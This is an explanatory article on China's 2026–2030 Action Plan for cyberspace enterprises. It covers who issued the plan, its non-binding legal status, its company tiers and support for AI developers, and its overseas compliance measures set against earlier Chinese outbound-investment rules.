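# China's 2026 plan for "cyberspace enterprises" and its call to comply with overseas laws

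## What is the plan, and who issued it?

The Action Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of Cyberspace Enterprises (2026–2030) (促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划) is a Chinese policy document for the technology industry. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that sets China's internet and digital policy, released it on 21 August 2026. "Cyberspace enterprises" is an official category covering internet platforms, AI labs, computing firms and cybersecurity firms. The part on foreign markets drew attention because headlines presented it as an order to obey overseas laws. Chinese officials used softer language, writing of "orderly" expansion and guidance on compliance.

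Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the official announcement that evening as *中央网络安全和信息化委员会印发《促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划（2026-2030年）》* (2026). It outlines seven "actions" (行动) containing 21 measures. The full text came out alongside it, as did a Q&A, Xinhua's *《促进网信企业高质量发展行动计划（2026-2030年）》答记者问* (2026), in which an unnamed official of the Commission's office explained the plan's purpose. The announcement gives the timing only as "recently" (近日), so it is unclear when the Commission approved the plan.

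### One office with two names

Xi Jinping has chaired the Commission since it was founded in 2014 as a "leading small group" of senior officials. The Party turned it into a commission in 2018. Its members are leaders with other jobs, so a standing office (中央网信办) does the daily work.

China also has a state internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC (国家互联网信息办公室). The CAC registers algorithms and generative AI services, reviews transfers of data out of the country and punishes websites and apps. It formally belongs to the government and the other body to the Party, but in practice they are the same organisation, with the same staff and website. The Chinese phrase for this is "one institution, two nameplates" (一个机构两块牌子), and officials sign with whichever name suits the task.

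The arrangement is meant to let these officials use the Party office's authority to coordinate ministries that outrank an ordinary regulator, and the CAC's legal powers as a state agency to write rules and impose fines. *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security* (Mok, 2026) lists the CAC as the issuer of July 2026 guidance for companies on sending data abroad, including personnel records. The officials issued the Action Plan under the Party name instead.

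Coverage of the plan therefore disagrees about who issued it. China Daily's *Plan to boost core tech and AI in cyberspace sector* (2026) credits the Commission. *CAC Released Action Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of Cyberspace*, from the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), an industry body, credits the regulator. *China's five-year internet-tech plan targets AI chips, cutthroat competition* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, also attributes the document to "China's top internet regulator". The Commission issued the plan, though the confusion is understandable because it was announced on a website that the two bodies share. The issuer affects how the plan should be read. A Party commission's plan mainly assigns tasks to officials, but a lawyer who believes that the CAC issued it will search it for duties and fines, as in any regulator's rule.

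### What an action plan is

Chinese authorities issue many action plans (行动计划), on subjects from data centres to human rights. These plans usually cover a set period and include goals and a list of tasks. The national human rights plan for the same five years, published in June as People's Daily's *国家人权行动计划（2026—2030年）* (2026), contains goals for the period, tasks with indicators, and concrete measures, according to its introduction.

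None of this is legislation. Leaving local law aside, Chinese legislation has four ranks:

1. The constitution.
2. Laws (法律), which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes.
3. Administrative regulations (行政法规), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues.
4. Departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and agencies such as the CAC make for their own fields.

Beneath all four lies a mass of notices, opinions and guidelines that lawyers call "normative documents" (规范性文件).

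China has internet rules at each legal level below the constitution. The Cybersecurity Law has the rank of a law, and it is strict. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Fang points out in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the amendment raised the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). Critical information infrastructure means networks whose failure would endanger the country. Fang also describes the law as the main law above the regulations, rules and normative documents on online content.

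The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例*, a regulation on network data security, ranks one level lower. It is based on three laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, and extends legal liability to anyone outside China who handles data in a way that harms Chinese national security. Departmental rules rank below it, including the measures on data-security risk assessments that the CAC issued jointly with two ministries. According to MLex's *China details data-security risk reviews as new rules take effect* (2026), those measures took effect on 20 August, one day before the Action Plan appeared.

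Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and rules can create a fine, and normative documents cannot. A plan from a Party commission is outside the state's hierarchy of legal documents, so nobody can fine a company merely for falling short of the Action Plan. The Commission can direct officials to act, though, and its office explains how in questions and answers carried by Xinhua. Most of the work it describes is closer to supporting companies than to policing them. Ministries will consult through an existing national mechanism for informatization, the Chinese term for spreading digital technology through the economy, government and society. The Commission's office will monitor how cyberspace enterprises are doing, hear their opinions regularly and evaluate the policies. Local offices will find out what difficulties companies face and publicise the support on offer.

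An action plan can still lead to laws later, and parts of this one list intended legislation without giving dates. CCTV News' *分类分级支持网信企业发展 加快培育更多瞪羚企业* (2026), the most detailed of the state media accounts, reports that the Commission wants faster legislation on AI, online abuse, the digital economy, internet platforms and blockchain. The Commission also wants supporting rules for two regulations already in force, the one on protecting minors online and the network data regulation just described.

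### The five-year period and the 2030 goals

The dates in the title match those of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030. The Party's Central Committee set the programme's direction at its Fourth Plenum in October 2025, and ministries have been issuing more specific plans under it since then. The Commission's office calls the Action Plan a concrete step to carry out the Party's decisions on internet work for the period.

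Some related plans cover the same companies. CGTN (2026) reported in June on a plan for the platform economy that sets goals for 2028 and includes more AI innovation by platform companies and more transparent algorithms. A large internet company may well fall under both plans.

The core industries of the digital economy grew from 7.8% of China's GDP to more than 10.5% during the previous five-year period, according to CCTV News. By 2030, the Commission wants cyberspace enterprises to be markedly stronger overall, with better technology, products and services, and to play a more prominent role in economic and social development. It also wants a fully improved industrial ecosystem and business environment, and sounder rules for safe and orderly growth.

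None of these goals has a numerical target, which is a choice, because Chinese action plans often include many. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for industrial internet platforms, the systems that connect factory machines to software. Xinhua's *China issues action plan to boost high-quality development of industrial internet platforms* (2026) lists its targets for 2028: more than 450 influential platforms, up from over 340; more than 120 million connected devices, up from over 100 million; and a penetration rate above 55%. The Commission's office has also set numerical targets before. It co-wrote a plan for computing infrastructure with the same ministry, and CSET's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes an appendix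 of metrics for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

These goals include no figures that officials could use in 2030 to check whether China met them. They set no target for overseas sales or for the number of companies abroad. Perhaps the category is too broad for a single measure, since few would suit both a chip designer and a shopping app.

### The seven actions

The official summaries give a total of 21 measures but do not number them. The items under the seven headings add up to 21 if the general scheme for cultivating companies and its three classes of company are counted separately. Counted this way, the actions are as follows.

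1. Cultivating companies (four measures). Officials will set up a scheme for supporting promising cyberspace enterprises and sort them into three classes, with different help for each.
2. Innovation (three measures). The Commission wants breakthroughs in core technologies, a leading role for companies in research, and faster commercial use of the results.
3. Upgrading other industries (four measures). Technology companies are to help digitise manufacturing, the countryside and consumer spending. They are also to cut their own environmental footprint.
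4. Overseas markets (two measures). The state will support orderly "going out" (走出去), the official phrase for expansion abroad, and build a system of services for companies that do it.
5. Safe and orderly development (three measures). Regulators will guard a "bottom line" on security, prevent disorderly competition and strengthen internet law.
6. The business environment (two measures). Officials will promote fair competition in the market and a friendlier climate for companies online.
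7. Resources (three measures). Companies will get help with finance, data and skilled staff.

The three classes under the first action show that the state openly intends to pick companies. CCTV News gives a one-word aim for each class. Officials will make "ecosystem-leading" companies, the giants on which many others depend, *strong* (做强), and encourage them to take part in global technical cooperation. They will make the leaders of particular industries *excellent* (做优), with a competitive core in their own niche. They will make young, fast-growing companies *big* (做大), mainly with capital, hoping to produce more "gazelles" (investors' name for very fast-growing firms) and "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars).

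The plan covers AI mostly under innovation. China Daily lists high-end AI chips, better large language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It also says the Commission encourages companies to join open-source projects. MLex adds embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines). The core technologies include high-end chips, basic and industrial software, network communications and security tools and, in the longer term, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces. China Daily also mentions priority and fast-track reviews for patents and other intellectual property. Capable companies may lead national research projects, according to CCTV News.

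### How much is support, and how much is discipline?

Twelve of the 21 measures offer companies some kind of help. They cover the scheme for cultivating companies, innovation, the business environment, and the supply of money, data and people. Another four, on upgrading other industries, are closer to a list of services that the state expects from the technology sector. Three concern discipline, and two concern foreign markets.

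Counting measures is a crude way to weigh a policy, because a single new law on AI could matter more to a lab than all twelve kinds of help together. MLex, whose readers are mostly lawyers and compliance staff, gives the disciplinary measures far more space than the count would suggest. Its summary lists tighter oversight of data risks, algorithms and cutthroat competition alongside the push for chips and models. Chinese officials use "disorderly competition" (无序竞争) and similar terms largely for price wars that leave a whole industry without profits, so the oversight of competition is partly meant to protect companies from one another.

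The plan also disciplines people other than the companies themselves. Under the business environment action, CCTV News reports, the authorities will continue their long-running campaigns to clean up the internet and use them against people who smear companies and entrepreneurs, publish false product reviews or disparage products and services. Officials will also do more to refute rumours about companies and handle more of the complaints that cyberspace enterprises file over online infringement. Critical product reviewers have less reason than technology companies to welcome these measures, especially since officials will decide whether a harsh review counts as false.

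The plan's stated principles give encouragement and regulation equal weight, although encouragement is ahead in the count above. The Commission's announcement, carried by Xinhua, pairs encouragement with regulation, policy guidance with management by law, and economic with social benefit. The accompanying questions and answers trace the pairing to Xi, who has called in the same passage for firm support to make these companies bigger and stronger and for more regulation and guidance.

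Foreign markets also get little space in the reporting. China Daily leaves them to its last paragraph, and CCTV News gives them two sentences. But the Commission gives the subject some weight. CCTV News lists four weaknesses that the Action Plan is meant to remedy, and one is that Chinese cyberspace enterprises have not expanded abroad widely or deeply enough. The other three are domestic: limited control over core technologies, too little benefit to other industries and an uneven spread of resources.

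## Which companies count as cyberspace enterprises?

The Chinese term for "cyberspace enterprises" is 网信企业 (*wangxin qiye*). *Wangxin* is short for 网络安全和信息化, "cybersecurity and informatization". The Action Plan opens by describing these companies as having network information technology as their core driving force and cybersecurity and informatization as their main business (以网络信息技术为核心驱动力、以网络安全和信息化为主要业务). The second half of this description is nearly circular, since it only spells out the abbreviation.

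China Daily translates the name as "cyberspace enterprises", and USITO translates it as "cyberspace and informatization enterprises". China Daily's version is easier to use, but it omits "informatization", the half of the term that covers most of the companies.

CCTV News adds basic communications companies to the platforms, AI labs, computing firms and cybersecurity firms already mentioned, and ends its list of examples with "etc." Doing either cybersecurity or informatization must be enough to qualify, although a strict reading would require both, because the examples include AI labs and few of those sell security software.

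Informatization is such a broad idea that almost any technology company qualifies. The only real limit is the phrase "main business", which presumably excludes a bank with a popular app or a carmaker that trains its own driving models.

### An eight-year-old label

Xi used a narrower term in April 2016, when he spoke of the "national responsibility" of internet companies (互联网企业). DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, includes the phrase in a timeline of his vocabulary in *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*.

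The broader term was in official use by 30 March 2018, when the Commission's office and the securities regulator jointly issued a document on raising money for such companies. DigiChina translated the document as *Guiding Opinions on Promoting Capital Markets* (2018). It places "cybersecurity and informatization enterprises" in sectors that include the internet, information equipment manufacturing, information transmission and IT services. It has no definition like the one in the Action Plan and does not mention AI. DigiChina's *Unleashing China's Capital Markets to Build a 'Cyber Superpower'* (2018) treats the companies as China's information and communications technology sector.

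Three weeks later Xi used the term at a national conference, according to the Xinhua summary translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018). In that speech he called for bigger and stronger companies, and the Commission's office quoted this call in August 2026 to explain the Action Plan. The summary uses "Internet enterprises" when Xi discusses harmful content and rumours. That may be an accident of the summary, but the broader term does seem to be the one used when discussing industrial growth.

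The label already came with supervision in 2018. The two agencies promised to help companies with stock market listings and mergers, and planned to share information about the companies' listing applications and violations. A company that wanted to raise money therefore had reason to stay on good terms with the internet regulator.

The term has stayed in use since the August announcement. In October 2026 the Commission issued a national informatization plan for the same five years, and Xinhua's report on it repeats the goal of making cyberspace enterprises markedly stronger by 2030. Guangming Online's account lists a separate "overseas development action" for them. The category is not new, but it now explicitly includes AI companies.

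### Three tiers

Being counted as a cyberspace enterprise brings a company little by itself, because most of the tailored help is for "high-quality" (优质) ones. Officials will enter them in a database and then sort them into the three tiers. They will also bring in investors, accountants, law firms and patent specialists to advise these companies.

| Tier | Which companies | Support | What officials want from them |
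|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem-leading (生态主导型) | Companies able to lead on technology and standards, combine resources and markets, and build an industry around themselves | Encouragement to join global technical cooperation and build an internationally competitive ecosystem | Share technology, staff, money, sales channels and data with smaller companies; face foreign market risks together |
| Industry-leading (产业引领型) | Leaders of a particular niche | Help in integrating their supply chains; backing to lead work on technical standards | Faster research and industrial use; cooperation with traditional and smaller companies |
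| High-growth innovative (高成长创新型) | Small and medium-sized technology companies that grow and innovate quickly | Support for listing at home or abroad; faster review of domestic listings | Specialise and develop a distinct technology |

The plan offers the largest companies the least concrete help and makes the most requests of them. Elsewhere in the plan, the Commission asks both upper tiers to help smaller companies go abroad, offer them affordable data tools and help suppliers cut emissions. The clearest promise to the bottom tier is about access to capital, which matters most to a start-up. The Commission also wants government funds to invest early and for the long term in small companies.

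The plan sets no thresholds for revenue, staff or market value. Officials have yet to write the grading standards, and the plan does not specify whether the database will be public or whether a company can appeal against its grade. Local schemes can be far more specific. Shanghai's plan for high-growth companies, which China Electronics News described in *上海促进高成长企业加快发展* (2025), sets a target of more than 1,000 companies by 2027: 400 "potential gazelles", 300 gazelles, 200 "potential unicorns" and 100 unicorns. The city also publishes an annual list. The national standards may be similar, but the Commission has not committed to numbers.

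### Four test cases

Neither the Action Plan nor CCTV News names a company, so the placements below are inferences from the wording.

Qi An Xin, a Beijing company that sells security software and services to governments and businesses, is easy to classify as a cyberspace enterprise because its main business is cybersecurity. It would probably count as industry-leading, because it is a large company in one specialised field.

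DeepSeek qualifies as an AI company, though its tier is harder to guess. The Hangzhou lab is young and specialised, which points to the high-growth tier, but that tier is for small and medium-sized companies. Many other developers build on DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That influence seems closer to the ability to lead technology that the Commission looks for in the top tier. The standards will need to define whether "ecosystem" refers to a large commercial group or can also cover a widely used model.

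Alibaba fits several of CCTV's examples because it runs shopping platforms, sells cloud computing and develops the Qwen models. It is one of the clearest candidates for the ecosystem-leading tier.

PDD, which owns Temu and its Chinese sister site Pinduoduo, is the hardest company to classify, but it counts as a cyberspace enterprise, probably in the top tier. Selling clothes and kitchenware is hard to describe as informatization, but PDD earns most of its money by selling advertising and transaction services to merchants, and CCTV's list includes internet platforms. The plan's competition measures also suggest that PDD is included. They cover platform fees, excessive subsidies and forcing merchants to choose one platform over another (二选一), which a plan that excluded shopping sites would be unlikely to address.

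The Commission writes of "our country's" cyberspace enterprises, but its definition has no test of registration, ownership or location to establish which companies are Chinese. PDD's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and gives Dublin as its head office. Alibaba's parent is also a Cayman company. Officials in Beijing are unlikely to exclude either company for that reason.

### What the plan offers AI developers

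Most of the direct support for AI is in one sentence about core technologies. The Commission wants progress on high-end chips and high-performance training clusters, which are large groups of linked chips that labs use to train models. Clusters matter more in China than elsewhere because US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and linking more of the weaker ones partly makes up for this.

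The same sentence covers foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers build applications on. It lists large language models, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and world models (which predict how an environment will change). For agents and embodied intelligence, the Commission uses a looser verb, 布局, roughly "position themselves in".

The plan's brief encouragement to join open-source projects does not mention publishing model weights. A lab such as DeepSeek could reasonably cite it to support its releases, but not as a promise that officials will always allow them.

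Other measures would help AI developers less directly:

- Demand: the Commission encourages specialised models and agents for manufacturing, along with AI for farming and medical services.
- Data: companies are to build high-quality industrial datasets.
- Energy: new computing centres should go up alongside renewable power, with wider use of liquid cooling.
- Staff: cities may let scarce specialists register as residents directly, which is valuable in a country where residence status affects access to schools and other services.
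- Influence: companies will have a regular part in decisions on science and technology policy.

The plan gives no budget for these measures. In one case, the Commission encourages companies to give help rather than receive it, by providing computing power to universities and research institutes, which may not support AI labs that are short of chips themselves.

AI developers also face enforcement under the plan, as officials will continue their campaign on algorithms and do more against misuse of AI. The instruction that companies providing content keep to the "correct political direction" could apply to a lab with a public chatbot. The plan has no measure on testing powerful models for dangerous capabilities before release, although the AI legislation that the Commission wants could add one.

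### One label at home, several abroad

Foreign regulators have no category that matches "cyberspace enterprise". The European Union, for example, regulates companies largely by what they do, and one company can have several legal roles at once.

Alibaba has at least three roles under EU law. Its AliExpress marketplace is a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Where Alibaba decides why and how to use customers' personal data, it is a "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation. Its Qwen models can also make it a "provider" of general-purpose AI under the AI Act. Temu, which PDD owns, is also a very large online platform and handles shoppers' data, but running a marketplace does not by itself make PDD a provider of AI models.

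DeepSeek has a different combination of roles, as a model provider and, through its chatbot, a data controller. If Qi An Xin sold its software in Europe, it would fall under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers manufacturers of digital products.

Binding Chinese rules, like European ones, sort companies by activity. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security issued new rules on police inspections, in force since 1 October. According to ChinaTechNews's *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026), they apply to internet service providers, software vendors, data processors and personal information handlers, among others. A personal information handler is the closest Chinese equivalent of a European controller. Alibaba's lawyers in Hangzhou, much like their colleagues in Brussels, therefore have to determine in which capacity the company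 is acting. They can't determine this from the term "cyberspace enterprise", which is a category for industrial policy.

### Is one category useful?

The best argument for a single category is that the companies combine different kinds of business. A marketplace may own a cloud division that trains models and rents out chips. Separate plans for e-commerce, computing and AI would give such a company three sets of officials, each seeing only part of it. Xi made a similar case for coordination in general in a 2018 speech. In the official English text, *Redouble Our Efforts to Strengthen Cyber Capabilities* (2025), he argues that internet work needs more coordination because it involves so many sectors. A broad category would also still cover companies whose business changes, such as a lab that only published research last year but may run a popular app this year.

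The Commission has not brought these companies under a single category. The June plan for "platform enterprises", which the industry ministry issued with six other departments, also covers open source and international expansion, according to USITO's *MIIT and Six Other Departments Release the Action Plan* (2026). The Securities Times reported that the departments want these companies to develop general-purpose AI models, industry models and agents. Alibaba therefore gets nearly the same message about AI from two sets of officials, once as a "cyberspace enterprise" and once as a "platform enterprise". The Commission's coordination has not prevented this duplication, though it might prevent contradictions.

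The category is also too broad to be a good guide to risk. A shopping app and a security company have different customers and hold different data, and a foreign government would worry about them for different reasons. The shared label could also hurt the shopping app, because in the 2018 speech Xi described cybersecurity and informatization as the area of military-civil integration with the most potential. A foreign official who already distrusts Chinese apps could quote that line against any company on the Commission's list, however little it has to do with the army.

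These faults are tolerable when officials hand out support at home, since they can correct a bad grade or write a separate scheme for chip designers. They matter more for compliance abroad, because the companies need different advice. Useful advice would start with models and the chatbot for DeepSeek, and with sellers and the goods they list for Temu. Officials will have to divide the category again before they can give any of these companies much useful guidance on foreign law.

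## What does the plan ask of companies abroad, and is it binding?

In the official accounts of the Action Plan, the Commission promises companies support abroad, including guidance on compliance, but does not order them to obey foreign law. Chinese authorities have previously told companies to follow host-country law in firmer language and in documents with more legal force.

### The wording of the overseas measures

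The Q&A published by Xinhua gives only the titles of the two overseas measures. CCTV News gives more of their content, in four phrases.

| Key words | Close translation | What the verb does | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 支持和鼓励…参与国际竞争 | Support and encourage (cyberspace enterprises) to take part in international competition | Encourages | Officials |
| 在防范风险的前提下有序"走出去" | (Support strong companies in) "going out" in an orderly way, on condition of guarding against risks | Supports, with a condition | Officials, though companies presumably have to meet the condition |
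| 构建企业出海服务体系 | Build a service system for companies going overseas | Promises a service | Officials |
| 加强…海外经营合规指引 | Strengthen compliance guidance for (their) overseas operations | Promises guidance | Officials |

None of these phrases has a grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy documents, where readers understand the subject to be the state. "Strengthen compliance guidance" is therefore an instruction to officials to produce more or better guidance, and does not require companies to follow it. Chinese drafters can state a command plainly with 应当 ("shall") or 不得 ("must not"), but neither term appears in the official accounts of the overseas measures.

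The second phrase lists computing power, cloud services and AI as the fields whose strong companies deserve support. It doesn't mention online shopping, although Temu and AliExpress are among the best-known Chinese services abroad. The list ends with 等 ("and others"), so online shopping isn't excluded, but naming only these three fields suggests they are the exports the Commission is keenest on.

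The same phrase contains the only condition, guarding against risks, but it is unclear whose risks the Commission means. A company's risks abroad include fines and bans. The state's risks include losing data or advanced technology, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The condition probably covers both kinds of risk.

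### Why "obey" is the wrong word

Headlines about an order to "obey" overseas laws describe the plan's offer of guidance as an instruction. They also specify overseas laws, but the Chinese wording doesn't specify whose rules companies should comply with. The word 合规 means conforming to rules, and it can refer to rules from anywhere.

The main Chinese guidelines on compliance abroad, *企业境外经营合规管理指引* (2018), define compliance to include following laws and regulations, international treaties, regulators' requirements, industry codes, business customs, ethics and a company's own internal rules. The definition does not separate Chinese law from foreign law. If the Commission uses the word in the same sense, its guidance could cover China's controls on technology exports as well as European privacy law.

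Some English-language coverage stayed closer to the official emphasis. Neither China Daily nor MLex mentioned foreign law in its headline. USITO referred to foreign markets only with the word "internationalization".

A company in France has to obey French law whether Beijing issues guidance or an order, but only an order would make Beijing a second enforcer. A lab that broke French law could then face punishment in both countries, and French officials could complain to Beijing that it was not enforcing its own rule.

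### Can anyone enforce it?

As explained above, the Action Plan cannot create a fine. The Commission's office doesn't mention any other penalty in its questions and answers. Officials could presumably leave a company with a bad record abroad out of the database of "high-quality" enterprises, though they have not said they will, and the company would then lose some support.

The only date in the official accounts is 2030, when the whole plan ends, and the compliance guidance has no deadline of its own. The office has not put any one agency in charge of the overseas measures or announced a duty for companies to report on their foreign business. It wants to monitor companies, which will require information about them, but so far it has described the monitoring as its own job.

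The plan has more weight for state-owned companies, which include China's large communications companies. The Party chooses their leaders, who are unlikely to treat a document from a commission chaired by Xi Jinping as optional. A 2017 measure on foreign investment by companies under the central government also lists compliance with Chinese and host-country law among the principles they must observe. The same principle calls for "orderly development" (有序发展), so the Action Plan's vocabulary dates from 2017 or earlier.

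A private lab such as DeepSeek is not under that rule. The Commission's office can still influence it, because the same officials, acting as the CAC, regulate the lab. If they told a lab informally that its troubles in Europe were embarrassing China, it would probably listen. But this pressure does not depend on the Action Plan, and officials could already apply it before August.

### What has happened since August

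Coordination between ministries is the part of the announced follow-up that matters most for the overseas measures, because the Commission's office has few tools abroad. The Commerce Ministry supervises outbound investment and has commercial staff in Chinese embassies, while the Foreign Ministry deals with host governments. As an internet regulator, the office can explain a European data law to a company in Hangzhou, but it needs these ministries to raise the company's case in Brussels.

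Monitoring could also be useful if officials use it to track foreign fines, bans and investigations and warn other companies about them. They have not said whether they will track such cases. The measures will be harder to evaluate without targets for foreign markets.

The National Informatization Plan of October 2026 is the clearest sign of continued interest. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Unveils Five-Year Cyberspace Blueprint Setting 2030 Targets for 6G* (2026), the plan's seven major action projects include the overseas expansion of cyberspace enterprises. The projects also cover mechanisms for cross-border data flows, which companies need to serve foreign users from China. The Commission will oversee the work in central departments and the regions, and will set up monitoring and evaluation here as well. The project makes foreign expansion, previously covered in a plan about one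 group of companies, part of the national programme for digital development, but it does not seem to add a legal duty.

No compliance guide for cyberspace enterprises seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and there is no sign that officials have punished or publicly criticised a company over the overseas measures.

Companies have said little publicly about the measures, but some had already asked for this sort of help. At a forum in Beijing in July, six weeks before the plan came out, the Baidu executive Luo Rong said that AI companies had to go abroad, that issues such as moving data across borders were now too much for any single company, and that companies urgently needed national guidance and support. National Business Daily's *国际局势与监管环境日益复杂，中国企业如何有序"走出去"* (2026) reported his remarks. At the same forum, Cai Kaiming, a lawyer at the firm Dacheng, advised companies to go beyond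 compliance and try to shape the rules by commenting on draft laws, at home and abroad, while regulators are still consulting on them.

A week after the plan's release, another lawyer, Gu Zhaoqin of Duan & Duan, said compliance is often the first major obstacle for Chinese AI companies abroad, ahead of technology. Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* reported that he wants companies to build compliance into their products from the outset. Lawyers have an interest in saying this, but Luo, who would be paying for the advice, made much the same complaint.

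Some local governments already provide the kind of services the plan promises. In September, CCTV News reported from Shanghai on United Imaging Intelligence, a medical AI company with more than 1,000 staff that is expanding in Europe, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The company has to find separate legal help for each country, and its compliance adviser named data and intellectual property as continuing difficulties. Shanghai has published a list of 240 lawyers, arbitrators and mediators with international experience, under a scheme it began in 2024, before the Action Plan. The city is also introducing an app that aims to connect a company with a lawyer anywhere in the world within an hour.

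### What compliance guidance looks like

In June 2026, Shenzhen's justice and commerce bureaus published a guide, *深圳市交易型跨境电子商务企业合规管理指引* (2026), for companies that own the goods they sell online across borders. It would cover a Shenzhen business that sells phone cases to Germans on Amazon, but not a marketplace such as Temu.

The guide starts with how companies should organise compliance. Large and medium-sized businesses can set up a full, independent compliance structure, and small ones can appoint compliance staff to suit their size and risks. All companies should find their risks, rank them, decide how to respond and review the results. They should also have a compliance unit or dedicated staff for important foreign markets.

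Twelve of the 33 articles are about operating abroad. They cover setting up a foreign company, employment, patents and trade secrets, trademarks, copyright, data, warehouses, shipping, marketplace rules, the environment, product safety and tax. Under most of them, a company should start from the law of the country concerned, work out where it might go wrong and create an internal procedure to prevent this. On data, for example, it should study the risks in collecting personal information, using it locally, sending it across borders and storing it, then set up controls for the whole process.

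None of the twelve articles names a country or a foreign statute. A trader selling to Germany would learn that product safety rules may apply there, but not what they are. The guide's list of domestic risks is much more precise. It cites Chinese laws by article number and gives the fines, such as 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a business that trades without registering and refuses to correct this.

Under Article 32, the guide is general, has no mandatory force (不具有强制性) and is for companies' reference, although many of its articles use 应, a short form of "shall". The force of a Chinese document depends more on its rank than on its wording. If the Commission's office publishes a guide, the word "shall" will not be enough to show that it is binding.

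A small exporter without a lawyer could find the Shenzhen guide useful as a checklist. An equivalent guide for AI would help DeepSeek much less, because DeepSeek needs to know what a particular European or Korean regulator will accept. That requires up-to-date advice for each country.

### Earlier instructions to follow local law

Chinese regulators told companies to obey host-country law long before they worried about AI. A 2008 State Council regulation on construction and engineering contracts abroad requires contractors to obey the law of the country where the project is.

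In 2014 the Commerce Ministry extended the idea to most other investors. Article 20 of its Measures for Overseas Investment Management (境外投资管理办法) provides that a company "shall require" (应当要求) the foreign businesses it invests in to obey the laws of the place of investment. It also covers respect for local customs, the environment and the protection of workers. The article uses a verb of command, is addressed to companies and is part of a departmental rule. The wording that officials have used for the overseas measures is weaker in all three respects. If the full Action Plan also repeated the old wording about observing local law, it would remind companies of an existing obligation without adding a new one.

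The 2014 rule was weak on enforcement. According to *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices, neither the Commerce Ministry's measures nor a parallel set from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, provided for fines. Officials could issue warnings, order corrections and cancel approvals. Companies needed approval mainly to send money out of China, so some lost interest in complying once they had sent it.

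China has also considered foreign standards when deciding whether an investment may go ahead. State Council guidance from August 2017 put investments that fail to meet the host country's environmental, energy or safety standards in a restricted category, along with property and hotel investments. This gave those standards some effect in Chinese administration, but only on certain subjects and mostly before the investment was made.

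The 2018 guidelines, issued jointly by seven government bodies, cover a much wider group of companies. They apply to foreign trade as well as investment and construction, so they include companies that sell services abroad without owning anything there. They list data and privacy protection among the requirements that companies should know, along with labour rights, bribery, competition and tax. Article 2 also allows for stricter rules, because companies must follow any provisions on compliance abroad that their industry's regulator has made. The Commission's office could set such rules for technology companies by issuing provisions instead of advice.

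Much of the pressure for these guidelines came from outside China, where Chinese companies had already run into trouble. Yi Fang, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Asian Legal Business that state-owned builders on Belt and Road projects had faced compliance investigations by the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Other companies had to meet host countries' rules for entering their markets and deal with American and European authorities enforcing their laws abroad. Liu Xiangwen of the firm Zhong Lun dates the wider concern to 2017, when Donald Trump first took office.

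In July 2021, the Commerce Ministry, the industry ministry and the Commission's office jointly issued separate guidelines for technology companies on investing abroad in the digital economy. China Justice Observer's *Guidelines for Outbound Investment and Cooperation on Digital Economy* (2021) lists them as nationwide policy that is still valid. They encourage companies to seize opportunities in overseas digital infrastructure, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Guidelines for Outbound Investment and Cooperation on Digital Economy* (2021). The internet regulator was therefore already involved in foreign expansion before the 2026 plan. Beijing had also made respect for host-country law part of its diplomacy in 2020, in its Global Data Security Initiative.

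The promise of a service system has a recent model. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the NDRC and two other agencies published a plan for supporting companies abroad, which MLex's *China unveils plan to support its outbound firms amid rising compliance risks* (2025) calls the first comprehensive one. It has several parts that the Action Plan's authors could simply borrow:

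- a national online platform with databases on treaties, tax, intellectual property and dispute resolution;
- service stations in important countries, run through Chinese business chambers, law firms and industrial parks;
- more training in compliance, some of it in person;
- support in trade and investment disputes, including mediation and arbitration.

Under the same plan, officials are to guide companies to localise their operations and fulfil their social responsibilities. The wording is close to that of the Action Plan, with officials giving guidance and companies making the decisions. *Framework on Overseas Corporate Social Responsibility* (Lin, 2026) describes a further guideline, from January 2026, that links Chinese law to international norms such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

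The Action Plan's contribution is narrow by comparison. It promises compliance guidance for cyberspace enterprises as a group, whereas the 2025 plan was for companies in general, and it singles out AI as an industry that should expand abroad.

### The 2026 regulation on outbound investment

Unlike the Action Plan, the State Council's regulation on outbound investment (国务院关于对外投资的规定), known as Order 837, sets out what Beijing can punish. It came into force on 1 July 2026, seven weeks before the Action Plan appeared, and is China's first administrative regulation on outbound investment in general. It covers companies, other organisations and individuals resident in mainland China. "Investment" includes gaining ownership, control or management rights over a foreign business, directly or indirectly, by contributing assets or providing finance or guarantees.

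Order 837 keeps the existing approval system, in which investments in sensitive countries or industries need approval and most others need only a filing with the authorities. According to Han Kun's lawyers, the main change is that supervision now continues after the money has left China, while the business operates and until it is sold.

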